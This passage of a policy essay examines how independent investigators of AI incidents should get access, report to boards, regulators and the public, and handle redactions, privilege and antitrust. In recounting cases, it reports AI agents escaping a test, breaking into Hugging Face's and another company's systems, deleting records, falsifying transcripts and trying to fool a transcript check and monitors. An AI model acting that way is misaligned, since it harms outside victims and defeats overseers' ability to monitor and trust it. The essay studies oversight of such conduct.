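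Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed similarly argued that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. They had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, and Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have a grievance and are not neutral, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them. Even so, staff who saw the dismissals will probably be more careful about what they tell the next investigator.

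The agreements also leave out most of what an incident investigation would need. METR wanted to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. Within the one training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, which could be very informative. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He welcomes the agreements as a first step but says they do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access, and that seems right.

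The differences between the better-documented agreements are mostly about who controls the text.

| Agreement | What the developer controls | What investigators can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Use of its own confidential facts; whether to leave silently | METR's conclusions, without approval |
| OpenAI monitoring review | Redactions, and whether readers hear of them | A broad summary |
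| METR at Anthropic | Redactions in narrow categories | Findings on risks, incidents and practices; objections to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Approval of the report | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Staff interviews, attestation and redactions | Two reports, including the effect of redactions |

### Who pays the investigators

A right to publish is worth less to investigators who would lose income by using it. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three of them. No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and its pay or other rewards should not depend on what it finds.

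The same day, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. By mid-October the partnership was still at an early stage, and Accenture had more limited access and publication rights than METR had.

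Accenture meets the first of the letter's conditions, since Anthropic does not own it. The second is a problem because Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its sales. Its size may help a little, because a large consulting firm can afford to lose one client. But the financial pressure comes as much from the sales it hopes to make alongside Anthropic as from the evaluation fee.

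Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Under a pooled scheme, every developer would pay a levy into a fund, and the fund would pay the investigators. A developer that disliked a report could not then cut off the investigators' income, though it could still deny them access. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. A researcher who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently, even if the developer pays nothing for the audit.

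METR is more financially independent. It relies on donations and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Companies do give it free access to their models, and its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has nonetheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In a field this small, most people qualified to investigate a developer will know someone who works there. Disclosure helps readers allow for such ties, which are a weaker reason for doubt than a shared sales operation.

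Goodfire is harder to classify. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz has reason to compare it to contract work. Outsiders should not count it as independent oversight just because it appears in the same announcement as METR.

### Appointment by the board and delivery to several recipients

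If a board committee appointed the investigators, it would choose the team, sign the contract and decide what questions to ask, and managers would have to supply the evidence. This would help most when evidence was missing. OpenAI's managers took nine days to agree to METR's request for broader data. A committee that had commissioned the inquiry could have ordered them to start collecting it at once.

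Directors who appoint the investigator could still choose a lenient one, and board appointment would make little difference at Meta or SpaceX, where the chief executive controls the shareholder vote. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A board that had to choose from an accredited list and use a standard contract would have less room to avoid a difficult inquiry, and would save weeks of negotiation after an incident.

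The contract should also name the recipients and have the investigators send the report directly to all of them on the same day. If managers receive it first, they can negotiate changes before anyone else has seen the first version. If OpenAI's safety committee had received METR's draft of 7 August when managers did, it could have asked why so much evidence was missing.

Recipients can still get different documents when delivery is simultaneous. Hugging Face needs details of its own servers that other developers should not see. The developer can also still correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The investigators could send the draft to managers and the committee together, allow a week for comments, and attach any unresolved objections to the final report.

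### Reporting triggers

A reporting trigger's usefulness depends on where the contract sets it. The table illustrates this by applying four possible triggers to OpenAI's experience in 2026.

| Possible trigger | When OpenAI's staff knew it had happened | Time before agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission | Late May | About six weeks |
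| Agents gain administrator control of an internal system | 5 July | Six days |
| Agents enter another organisation's systems | 20 July | None; nine days late |
| More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury | Never | None |

The first would have given the earliest warning, but it might produce many reports. Part-time directors would soon stop reading urgent notices if they received one for each of the 80 or more incidents that California alleges. They could receive a monthly list of minor cases and hear about the second kind within a day.

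Under that rule, OpenAI's committee would have heard about the 5 July takeover before testing resumed on 7 July. It might not have stopped the tests, because the responders would have told it only about a compromised server that they had already taken offline. A trigger guarantees that directors receive a warning, but not that they understand what it means. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors conduct a new review after a serious incident, which makes more sense than expecting directors to interpret the warning alone.

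Investigators also need reporting triggers that depend on what they find. A contract could require them to tell the board committee within a day if agents have tampered with records, if a large share of the evidence is missing, or if the investigators believe the danger is continuing. With such a trigger, OpenAI's committee would have learned of the falsified transcripts about ten days before the public did, and before the company restarted its largest training run.

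### Redactions and a referee

A right to redact any non-public information, like the one OpenAI had in August, covers nearly everything an investigator learns inside a company. If the right is limited to narrow categories, the developer has to give a reason for each cut. Anthropic's three categories would probably not have justified OpenAI's limit of thirty raw passages, since an agent's reasoning about how to fool a scorer is not customer data, legal advice or a description of the model's design. They also might not have covered the removed context on how OpenAI had trained the main model.

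Apollo's condition excludes a bad reason for redaction instead of listing acceptable ones. A list is easier to enforce, since a developer seldom admits that it wants to hide a finding to avoid embarrassment. The best contract would include both and require the developer to mark every redaction and name its category.

Investigators and developers will still disagree about borderline passages. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, METR can publicly object, but readers then have to decide whom to believe about a passage they cannot see. An outside referee could read the passage and rule, within about five working days, on whether it fell into a permitted category. The two sides would choose the referee in advance, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser. Meanwhile, the investigators would publish the report with the disputed passage blacked out, so that the developer could not use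 the dispute to delay it.

No agreement with public terms has such a referee. Adding one would mean that one more person sees the secret, and it would be hard to find a technical adviser without ties to an AI developer. These drawbacks seem acceptable because there should be only a handful of disputes. The board committee should receive the unredacted report regardless, so the referee would decide only what goes to people outside the company.

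### Protection against losing access

A developer that cannot edit a report can still decline to rehire the investigators who wrote it. The open letter, which had more than 200 signatories by October, also called for evaluators to be protected from retaliation by the companies, according to *Контроль замість безпеки*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. A contract could provide some of this protection by running for two or three years, letting only the board committee end it early, and requiring the developer to publish the reasons if that happens. An investigator who delivered bad news in the first year would then know that managers could not dismiss it before the contract ended.

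Some security measures developers have discussed would make investigators more dependent on them. One person familiar with the October negotiations told Reuters that the companies were considering barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule is meant to keep secrets from reaching competitors, and it is reasonable for individual researchers. But if it applied to a whole organisation, that organisation could embed with only one developer at a time and could lose all its embedded work after a single unwelcome report. Requiring separate teams for separate developers would protect the secrets with less dependence.

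Contracts cannot force a developer to renew. A law could require every large developer to have an accredited investigator. A company could still dismiss one, but it would have to let in another. Without such a law, investigators will have to weigh harsh criticism against the risk of losing future access, as METR has said it does.

### A schedule for the Hugging Face case

The illustrative schedule below shows what each recipient could have received if OpenAI had signed a contract with all these terms before July 2026. It starts on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and ends with the final report on 26 August, the day METR published its own report.

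| Recipient | Within a day (by 21 July) | Within a month (by 20 August) | After the final report (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Order to preserve all logs, files and model versions | Interim findings and a list of missing evidence | Full report; 90 days to answer each recommendation |
| Safety and Security Committee | Notice of the attack; names of the investigators and their questions | The same interim findings, sent directly; immediate word of falsified transcripts | Full report and a meeting with the investigators, without managers |
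| Public authority | Short notice of what happened and who may be at risk | Interim findings, in confidence | Full report, to read on OpenAI's premises if necessary |
| Hugging Face and other affected companies | Stolen credentials, times and addresses, as OpenAI identifies them | What the agents took, where they put it and their likely motive | All findings about the company's own systems |
| Other developers | Warning that agents had escaped a test and communicated through an internal service | Advice to check transcripts against a second record | Causes and lessons, without working attack methods |
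| Public | Brief statement of the known facts | Progress report, including any limits on access | Redacted report, with every cut marked and OpenAI's objections attached |

The first column contains no conclusions because nobody could have reached any in a day. OpenAI would have supplied most of its information, and did publish a statement on 21 July. The interim stage would have made the most difference. By 20 August the investigators had nearly complete transcripts from the message board and knew that some were unreliable. Other developers could have begun checking their own records six days before METR's report came out, and OpenAI's committee could have questioned the plan to resume training before OpenAI acted on it.

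An interim finding can be wrong. METR's team did not yet trust the data after its first visit, so a two-week deadline would have produced a very thin or misleading report. Investigators should therefore be free to write that they do not yet know, and should tell every recipient when a later finding replaces an earlier one.

The terms in the public authority's row are the hardest to put into practice. OpenAI could have promised by contract to let investigators brief an official, but no US agency was ready to receive the full report. The terms in the other rows needed only OpenAI's agreement, preferably before anything went wrong. METR and OpenAI settled their terms on 29 July, more than a week after the items in the schedule's first column would have been due.

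## Can conclusions be shared without exposing secrets or creating legal liability?

Developers raise six main objections to sharing investigators' conclusions. A report could reveal trade secrets, security weaknesses or personal data. Sharing it could also cause the developer to lose legal privilege, help people sue, or look like collusion with competitors. How much each objection matters depends on who reads the report. For instance, directors may already see their own company's secrets, but the company wants to keep those secrets from competitors.

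The table rates the objections as they apply to conclusions, not to raw logs or transcripts.

| Objection | Board | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | None | Weak | Strong for training methods | Strong for training methods |
| Security | None | Weak | Weak, because they may have the same flaw | Strong until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Privacy | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak once investigators remove names |
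| Legal privilege | None | Strong for lawyers' work | Strong for lawyers' work | Strong for lawyers' work |
| Liability | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Antitrust | None | None | Moderate | Weak |

### Trade secrets

To explain why agents learned to cheat, an investigator might have to describe the exercises the model practised on and the rewards it received. One paragraph of that description may be enough for a competitor to copy a training method that took the developer months of failed experiments to find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

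The argument for sharing conclusions while protecting secrets mostly holds, but it fails when the secret is also the evidence. A person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic's dealings with METR have since provided an example. In November, METR published its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that redactions had removed some of the "key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk". Anthropic also cut METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers know what METR concluded and that important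 support for it is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning, and no contract can completely solve that problem.

Most redactions are probably less damaging. METR reviewed the full text of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report and found the cuts justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. In Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions, each with its own footnote. METR considered how much they covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against society's interest in transparency, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft but keeps control of the analysis and wording, so a developer can protect a training method without rewriting the conclusion.

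Developers also disagree about what is too valuable to publish. OpenAI limited METR to thirty passages of raw reasoning. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, so that others could build on its analysis. A developer can evidently publish a long stretch of raw reasoning when it wants to. A limit on bulk release is still reasonable, since one transcript would help a competitor far less than OpenAI's 1,300 would.

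Another fear is that evaluators will remember secrets and use them elsewhere. Someone who learns at OpenAI that an expensive approach failed could save Anthropic months without copying any files. The Indian Express reported that the companies have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams. That might deter theft, but it would be a bad measure for an incident inquiry because it would also discourage staff from speaking frankly to investigators.

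METR already takes this risk seriously. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's output. Colleagues refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them against revealing a project through a calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a prediction market. Hackers have still targeted METR. In March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. METR also disclosed that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. It counted both episodes as near misses.

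Keeping the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises removes much of the hacking risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest also showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It is harder to control what evaluators remember, but six people from METR add little to the risk developers already face from their own engineers, who often move to competitors. California, where most of these companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that would prevent such moves.

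Trade secrets are a poor reason to keep conclusions from a board or a regulator. Directors must keep the company's confidences, and a company does not lose a trade secret by disclosing it in confidence. Federal officials who leak a trade secret can go to prison. A 2016 federal law also protects individuals who confidentially reveal a trade secret to an official in order to report a suspected violation of law. An investigator's contract cannot remove that protection, but the law would not cover reports of conduct that is alarming but legal.

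### Security weaknesses

While reviewing OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed these flaws would have shown readers how to exploit them.

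Security researchers have argued for decades about how to publish software flaws, and most have settled on delaying publication until a set deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. In 2021 makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline probably contributed to this, since makers knew the details would eventually be published. In 2025 the team also began announcing its reports within about a week of making them, naming the product but giving no technical details.

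The review of OpenAI's monitoring followed a similar timetable without a public deadline. The researchers published their summary on 22 October, 72 days after they finished. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A fixed deadline, with a check by the investigators before publication, would stop a developer from claiming indefinitely that it was still working on a fix.

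AI also creates difficulties that ordinary software does not. A software maker can send everyone a patch, but an AI developer may need months of training to remove a bad tendency from a model, and the training may not work. AI agents can also read what is published. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to fool a transcript check because the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect one. A model could likewise read a detailed public description of the monitor that is supposed to watch it.

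General conclusions are usually safer to share than details. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic disclosed that a new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. This disclosure hints at how to fool a monitor, but other developers can use it to decide what to test.

Other developers and the government should therefore hear about a weakness before the public does. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, which became known as Spectre and Meltdown. A group of large technology companies worked on repairs in secret for about seven months. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team until the news leaked in January 2018, and smaller cloud companies had to rush out their own repairs. The delay was reasonable, but the companies decided whom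 to tell early, and they should have included the government and the smaller cloud companies.

### Personal data in transcripts

The transcripts METR read at OpenAI mostly recorded agents working on hacking exercises, because they came from tests. Transcripts from an incident in ordinary use would be more private, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' plans, and few expect an outside researcher to read them. Tests can also pick up strangers' data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from the real company it attacked and deleted records. Those users may never have dealt with Anthropic.

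Investigators seldom need to name anyone in their conclusions. They can report how many customers an agent harmed and what it did to them without identifying any of them. Even whole transcripts can be shared under controls. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI had objected that this would invade users' privacy.

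Investigators can also leave much of the reading to software. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An outside team could design a similar search and see only the matches, with names removed. People would still need to read the most important passages, though. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

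Privacy is a much stronger objection to some investigations than to sharing their results. Under Anthropic's terms, METR cannot see customer data, so if Claude harmed a customer during ordinary use, METR might not be able to examine the conversation. Anthropic could ask the customer for consent or remove identifying details first. When an agent has broken into a company, privacy is a reason to share more with that company, because it needs to know exactly whose records the agent took so that it can warn those people.

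### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

After a serious incident, a company often calls a law firm first. The lawyers hire the technical investigators and receive their findings, hoping that two legal protections will apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. BRG's *Investigating AI Incidents and Misconduct* (2026) advises companies to involve lawyers before they define an inquiry's scope, collect data or write down any findings. It warns that the findings may otherwise be "discoverable, admissible, or otherwise exposed". BRG is a consulting firm with a commercial interest in such work, but its advice is conventional.

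Privilege is useful because lawyers can't advise a company properly if its staff are afraid to tell them what went wrong, and a company without honest advice is more likely to break the law again. But a company that gives a privileged communication to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone, including people who are suing it. Most federal appeals courts have refused to make an exception for documents volunteered to a regulator. Work-product protection is harder to lose, but disclosure to an opponent can end it, and a regulator investigating the company often counts as one. Sharing with the board is safe, because the company is the lawyers' client and directors act for the company.

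But hiring investigators through lawyers does not always make their report privileged. In 2019 the US bank Capital One learned that a hacker had obtained data on about 100 million Americans. The bank had retained the cybersecurity firm Mandiant since 2015, partly so that it could respond quickly to an incident, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). After the breach it hired outside lawyers, who engaged Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. On 26 May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020).

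The court asked whether Capital One had commissioned Mandiant's report because of the prospect of litigation and whether, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*, the report would have been prepared "in substantially the same form" without that prospect. Capital One could not show that the report would have been different. Mandiant had done much the same work that its existing contract covered, and the bank had classed Mandiant's retainer as a business expense rather than a legal one. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that it needed the report for more than the lawsuit.

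Many AI developers would probably fail the same test. They say they investigate incidents to make their models safer, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a root-cause analysis whether or not anyone sues. A report like METR's, which OpenAI wanted partly to inform the public, would be especially hard to present as preparation for a lawsuit. The ruling does not bind other courts, but in 2021 a federal judge in Washington ruled similarly in a case about a cyberattack on the law firm Clark Hill.

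Companies may have learned the wrong lesson from such rulings. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to make no recommendations or to write no report at all, and restricted which employees could see the conclusions. A developer that followed this advice would protect itself in court by withholding the findings from its own engineers.

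Under terms like Anthropic's with METR, a developer could try to hide information by calling it privileged, but it could not properly hide the incident itself. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what people tell a company's lawyers, not the underlying facts. An agent's transcript doesn't become privileged when someone sends it to a lawyer, and an engineer who told the lawyers why a test had restarted can still give METR the same facts. Anthropic has agreed to let its staff share confidential information with METR for the investigation of its incidents, initially for eight weeks.

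The internal review is more exposed to privilege claims. If lawyers direct the interviews and write the timeline, Anthropic could withhold both, and these are the documents most likely to show who ignored a warning. In a lawsuit, a party that withholds privileged documents normally has to list who wrote them, their dates and their general subjects, and the other side can ask a judge to check the claims. The published terms don't give METR such a list. A list would not reveal legal advice, and it would let METR tell readers whether the developer had withheld three memos or the whole internal inquiry.

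### Lawsuits by victims and shareholders

Developers could lose a lot of money over a candid report. Suppose investigators write that managers knew of a danger and carried on testing. A victim's lawyer would quote the sentence to a jury, and shareholders might use it against the directors. The developer's own staff would have spent time helping investigators produce that evidence, while a competitor that investigated nothing would have given its opponents much less of it.

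Publishing conclusions can expose a developer to legal liability, but keeping them secret offers less protection than it might seem. Several state attorneys general asked OpenAI for its records on 4 August, three weeks before METR's report came out. A developer's own publications can also be more useful to its opponents than an outsider's. Courts normally let plaintiffs use a company's statements against it, but they may exclude an outside report as hearsay (an out-of-court statement) unless its author testifies. Federal courts also don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but most don't extend this rule to the investigation behind the repairs.

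Anthropic has published damaging conclusions about its own models. In its later assessment it withdrew its July judgment that Claude's break-ins were closer to operational failures, called the models' behaviour reckless and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Recklessness can expose a defendant to punitive damages in American law, so using the word could carry legal risk. But Anthropic was describing its models, and a plaintiff would still have to prove fault by the people who ran the tests.

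Lawmakers and developers could reduce the risk in several ways.

| Option | Existing example | What victims could still use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep conclusions out of damages suits | NTSB accident reports | Factual findings, logs and witnesses | Victims must prove the cause again |
| Let developers send reports to a regulator without losing protection | Banks; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Original records and witnesses | Officials learn things that victims do not |
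| Write separate factual and legal reports | Target's 2013 data breach | The factual report | A developer can move awkward facts into the legal one |

Legal protection for reports submitted to regulators would address the privilege problem most directly. Since 2006, federal law has let banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is broader in one respect, because it prevents plaintiffs from using a company's required report to the government as evidence. Neither law makes the original records secret. If Congress applied the same terms to AI incident reports, developers would have little legal excuse for withholding an investigator's conclusions from a regulator.

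Companies can already produce separate reports under existing law. After hackers stole payment card data from Target, the retailer ran one investigation for the card companies and another to help its lawyers. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota protected most of the lawyers' material, partly because the ordinary investigation would give the plaintiffs the facts. Clark Hill later claimed to have done the same, but the judge in its case found no real sign of a second investigation and noted that the firm had shared its only full report with the FBI. To get the protection Target got, a developer would need two teams doing different work.

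Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided it does not leave a liability gap. Protection for developers should have the same limit. A rule that kept investigators' opinions out of court would encourage candour and only modestly weaken victims' cases, but a rule that also excluded logs or witnesses would seriously harm those cases for the sake of the developer's candour.

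### Antitrust

Competitors that share information can break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. After a lawsuit over public remarks, a cautious lawyer might well advise AI developers against meeting privately with competitors to discuss incidents.

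The subscribers allege an agreement to slow down, which would reduce what customers get. Sharing safety lessons is different. US courts generally weigh the benefits of sharing information against the harm to competition, and they are most suspicious of exchanges about prices and future output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning that agents can falsify transcripts seems much closer to that kind of information than to information about prices.

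The antitrust risk grows when developers discuss what they will do about a warning. If OpenAI told Anthropic that its agents had escaped from a test, both could safely search their records. If the two then agreed to delay their next models by three months, they would be limiting output together, even if the delay was wise. Each should decide alone whether to pause. An investigator can help by acting as an intermediary, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. Reports should leave out release dates, prices and computing plans, which other developers don't need in order to fix a flaw.

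Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman argued that safety work need not wait for one. Altman seems right about sharing incident conclusions, though a joint pause might require a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help because in December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

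A closed sharing group could also harm competition by leaving out smaller companies. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were present when the White House discussed its framework for frontier models in the summer, and that smaller and open-source labs feared such rules could entrench the largest developers. If only the five biggest developers learned how agents had escaped from a test, their smaller competitors would be less safe and would have a fair complaint about unequal treatment. Opening the group to any developer willing to keep shared information confidential would answer that complaint and make the group look less like a cartel.

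## Would wider sharing make investigations rarer or less accurate?

Even a developer with good legal protection may decide that letting investigators in isn't worth the trouble. No American law requires it to let them in after an incident, so one unwelcome report could lead it to refuse the next investigation, leaving the public without that report. Sharing conclusions early could also spread mistakes, because investigators of a complicated incident often misunderstand it at first.

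### The fear of scaring developers off

METR has been unusually open about this pressure, which it said influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted its Hugging Face report. METR explained in a footnote to the report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it wants to give them less reason to withhold information about misbehaving models.

METR said in its Frontier Risk Report that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Cutting such claims is ordinary editing, but METR did not mention doing the same with flattering ones. If it held those to a lower standard, the report would be slightly too favorable to the companies.

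One reader replied under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." On this view, the dependence is the problem, because investigators who soften a report to protect their access have already made it less valuable. METR can answer that a slightly softened report is better than none. The critics are right that dependence is the cause, but METR cannot remove it alone, because even investigators who are willing to criticize a company need to be invited back.

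### What developers did after critical reports

So far there is little sign that developers deny access to investigators who criticise them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI automating research and wrote that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the argument's rigour and a staff survey behind it, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Anthropic still engaged METR to investigate Claude's break-ins. It also let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, whereas OpenAI had confined METR to fixed dates.

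In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market listing at the time, and its chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the public reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the work showed why outside evaluators were a good idea. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the report harder to check.

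OpenAI also invited METR back, though for a narrower study than METR had proposed. If criticism has had an effect, it may have changed what investigators can examine or publish rather than whether they are given access. The public would find that harder to notice.

These examples come from two companies that have publicly promised to admit evaluators and would be embarrassed to stop, so they are not evidence about developers that have never invited evaluators. Developers also already leave some incidents undisclosed. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters made it public. A promise to keep investigators' conclusions private would probably not have changed that choice, because OpenAI was keeping the incident itself private.

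### When sharing is worth the loss

The total benefit of investigations is their number multiplied by their average value. Suppose sharing multiplies the average value by *k* and leaves a fraction *s* of the investigations that would otherwise have happened. Sharing then pays if

*k* × *s* > 1.

If sharing doubles the value of each investigation, total value falls only if sharing also cuts the number of investigations by more than half. For example, ten private investigations worth one unit each produce ten units of value. Six shared investigations worth two units each produce twelve, while four produce eight.

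| Effect of sharing on the value of each investigation | Fall in number that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| A quarter more | 20% |
| Half as much again | 33% |
| Double | 50% |
| Triple | 67% |

Nobody has measured *k* for AI incidents. It is probably large when several developers use the same supplier or training method, and small when the cause is a mistake specific to one company.

The simple version also assumes that the investigations deterred by sharing are of average value. Developers have the most to fear after their worst incidents, so the investigations that disappear may be the most useful ones. If those would have been twice as valuable as the average, sharing that doubles the value of each remaining investigation increases the total value only if it deters fewer than a quarter of investigations.

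Staff may also speak less freely if they expect what they say to be shared widely. If this lowers the value of each shared report by a fifth, sharing that would have doubled the total value of investigations raises it by only 60%, and a 37.5% fall in the number of investigations would cancel that gain. CNA reported that in October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. Such interviews should preserve some candour.

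The trade-off will depend on who receives the findings. Telling other developers about a weakness without revealing secrets should deter few companies from inviting investigators. Telling the board might deter managers more than one would expect, because directors can dismiss them. This is a good reason to let a board committee, rather than managers, decide whether to invite investigators.

### What compulsory access changes

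A law could give investigators a right to enter after a serious incident. A developer could then not refuse them entry because it disliked the last report, so *s* would stay close to 1 and sharing would be worthwhile if it added any value. But the developer could still search less thoroughly for incidents, keep fewer logs or classify serious cases as minor.

A legal duty to report can still leave many events unreported, as American hospitals show. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Many states also required hospitals to report certain events to them. About 12% of harmful events nationally met the states' criteria, but hospitals reported only about 1% of harmful events to the states. Staff often did not realise that they should report an event, even internally.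 The responders who found OpenAI's message board in June had a similar difficulty. They saw the facts but did not pass on why they mattered.

Danish aviation is a more encouraging example. In 2001, Denmark changed its law to make reporting compulsory, keep reports confidential and protect the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports in the previous year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so the increase wasn't just in trivial cases.

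Organisations can share the lessons of an incident without naming the people who reported it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then started a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and it removes names before passing on the lessons.

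Public comparisons can have worse effects. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. David Dranove and three colleagues found in 2003 that doctors and hospitals had responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, and that those patients' health had suffered. Other researchers credited New York's reports with reducing deaths, so the overall effect is disputed. An AI developer worried about a public ranking could similarly avoid the difficult tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

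The best arrangement for AI would therefore make reporting compulsory and protect the engineers who report. A developer should not get the same anonymity after a serious incident, because outsiders need to know whose agents attacked them.

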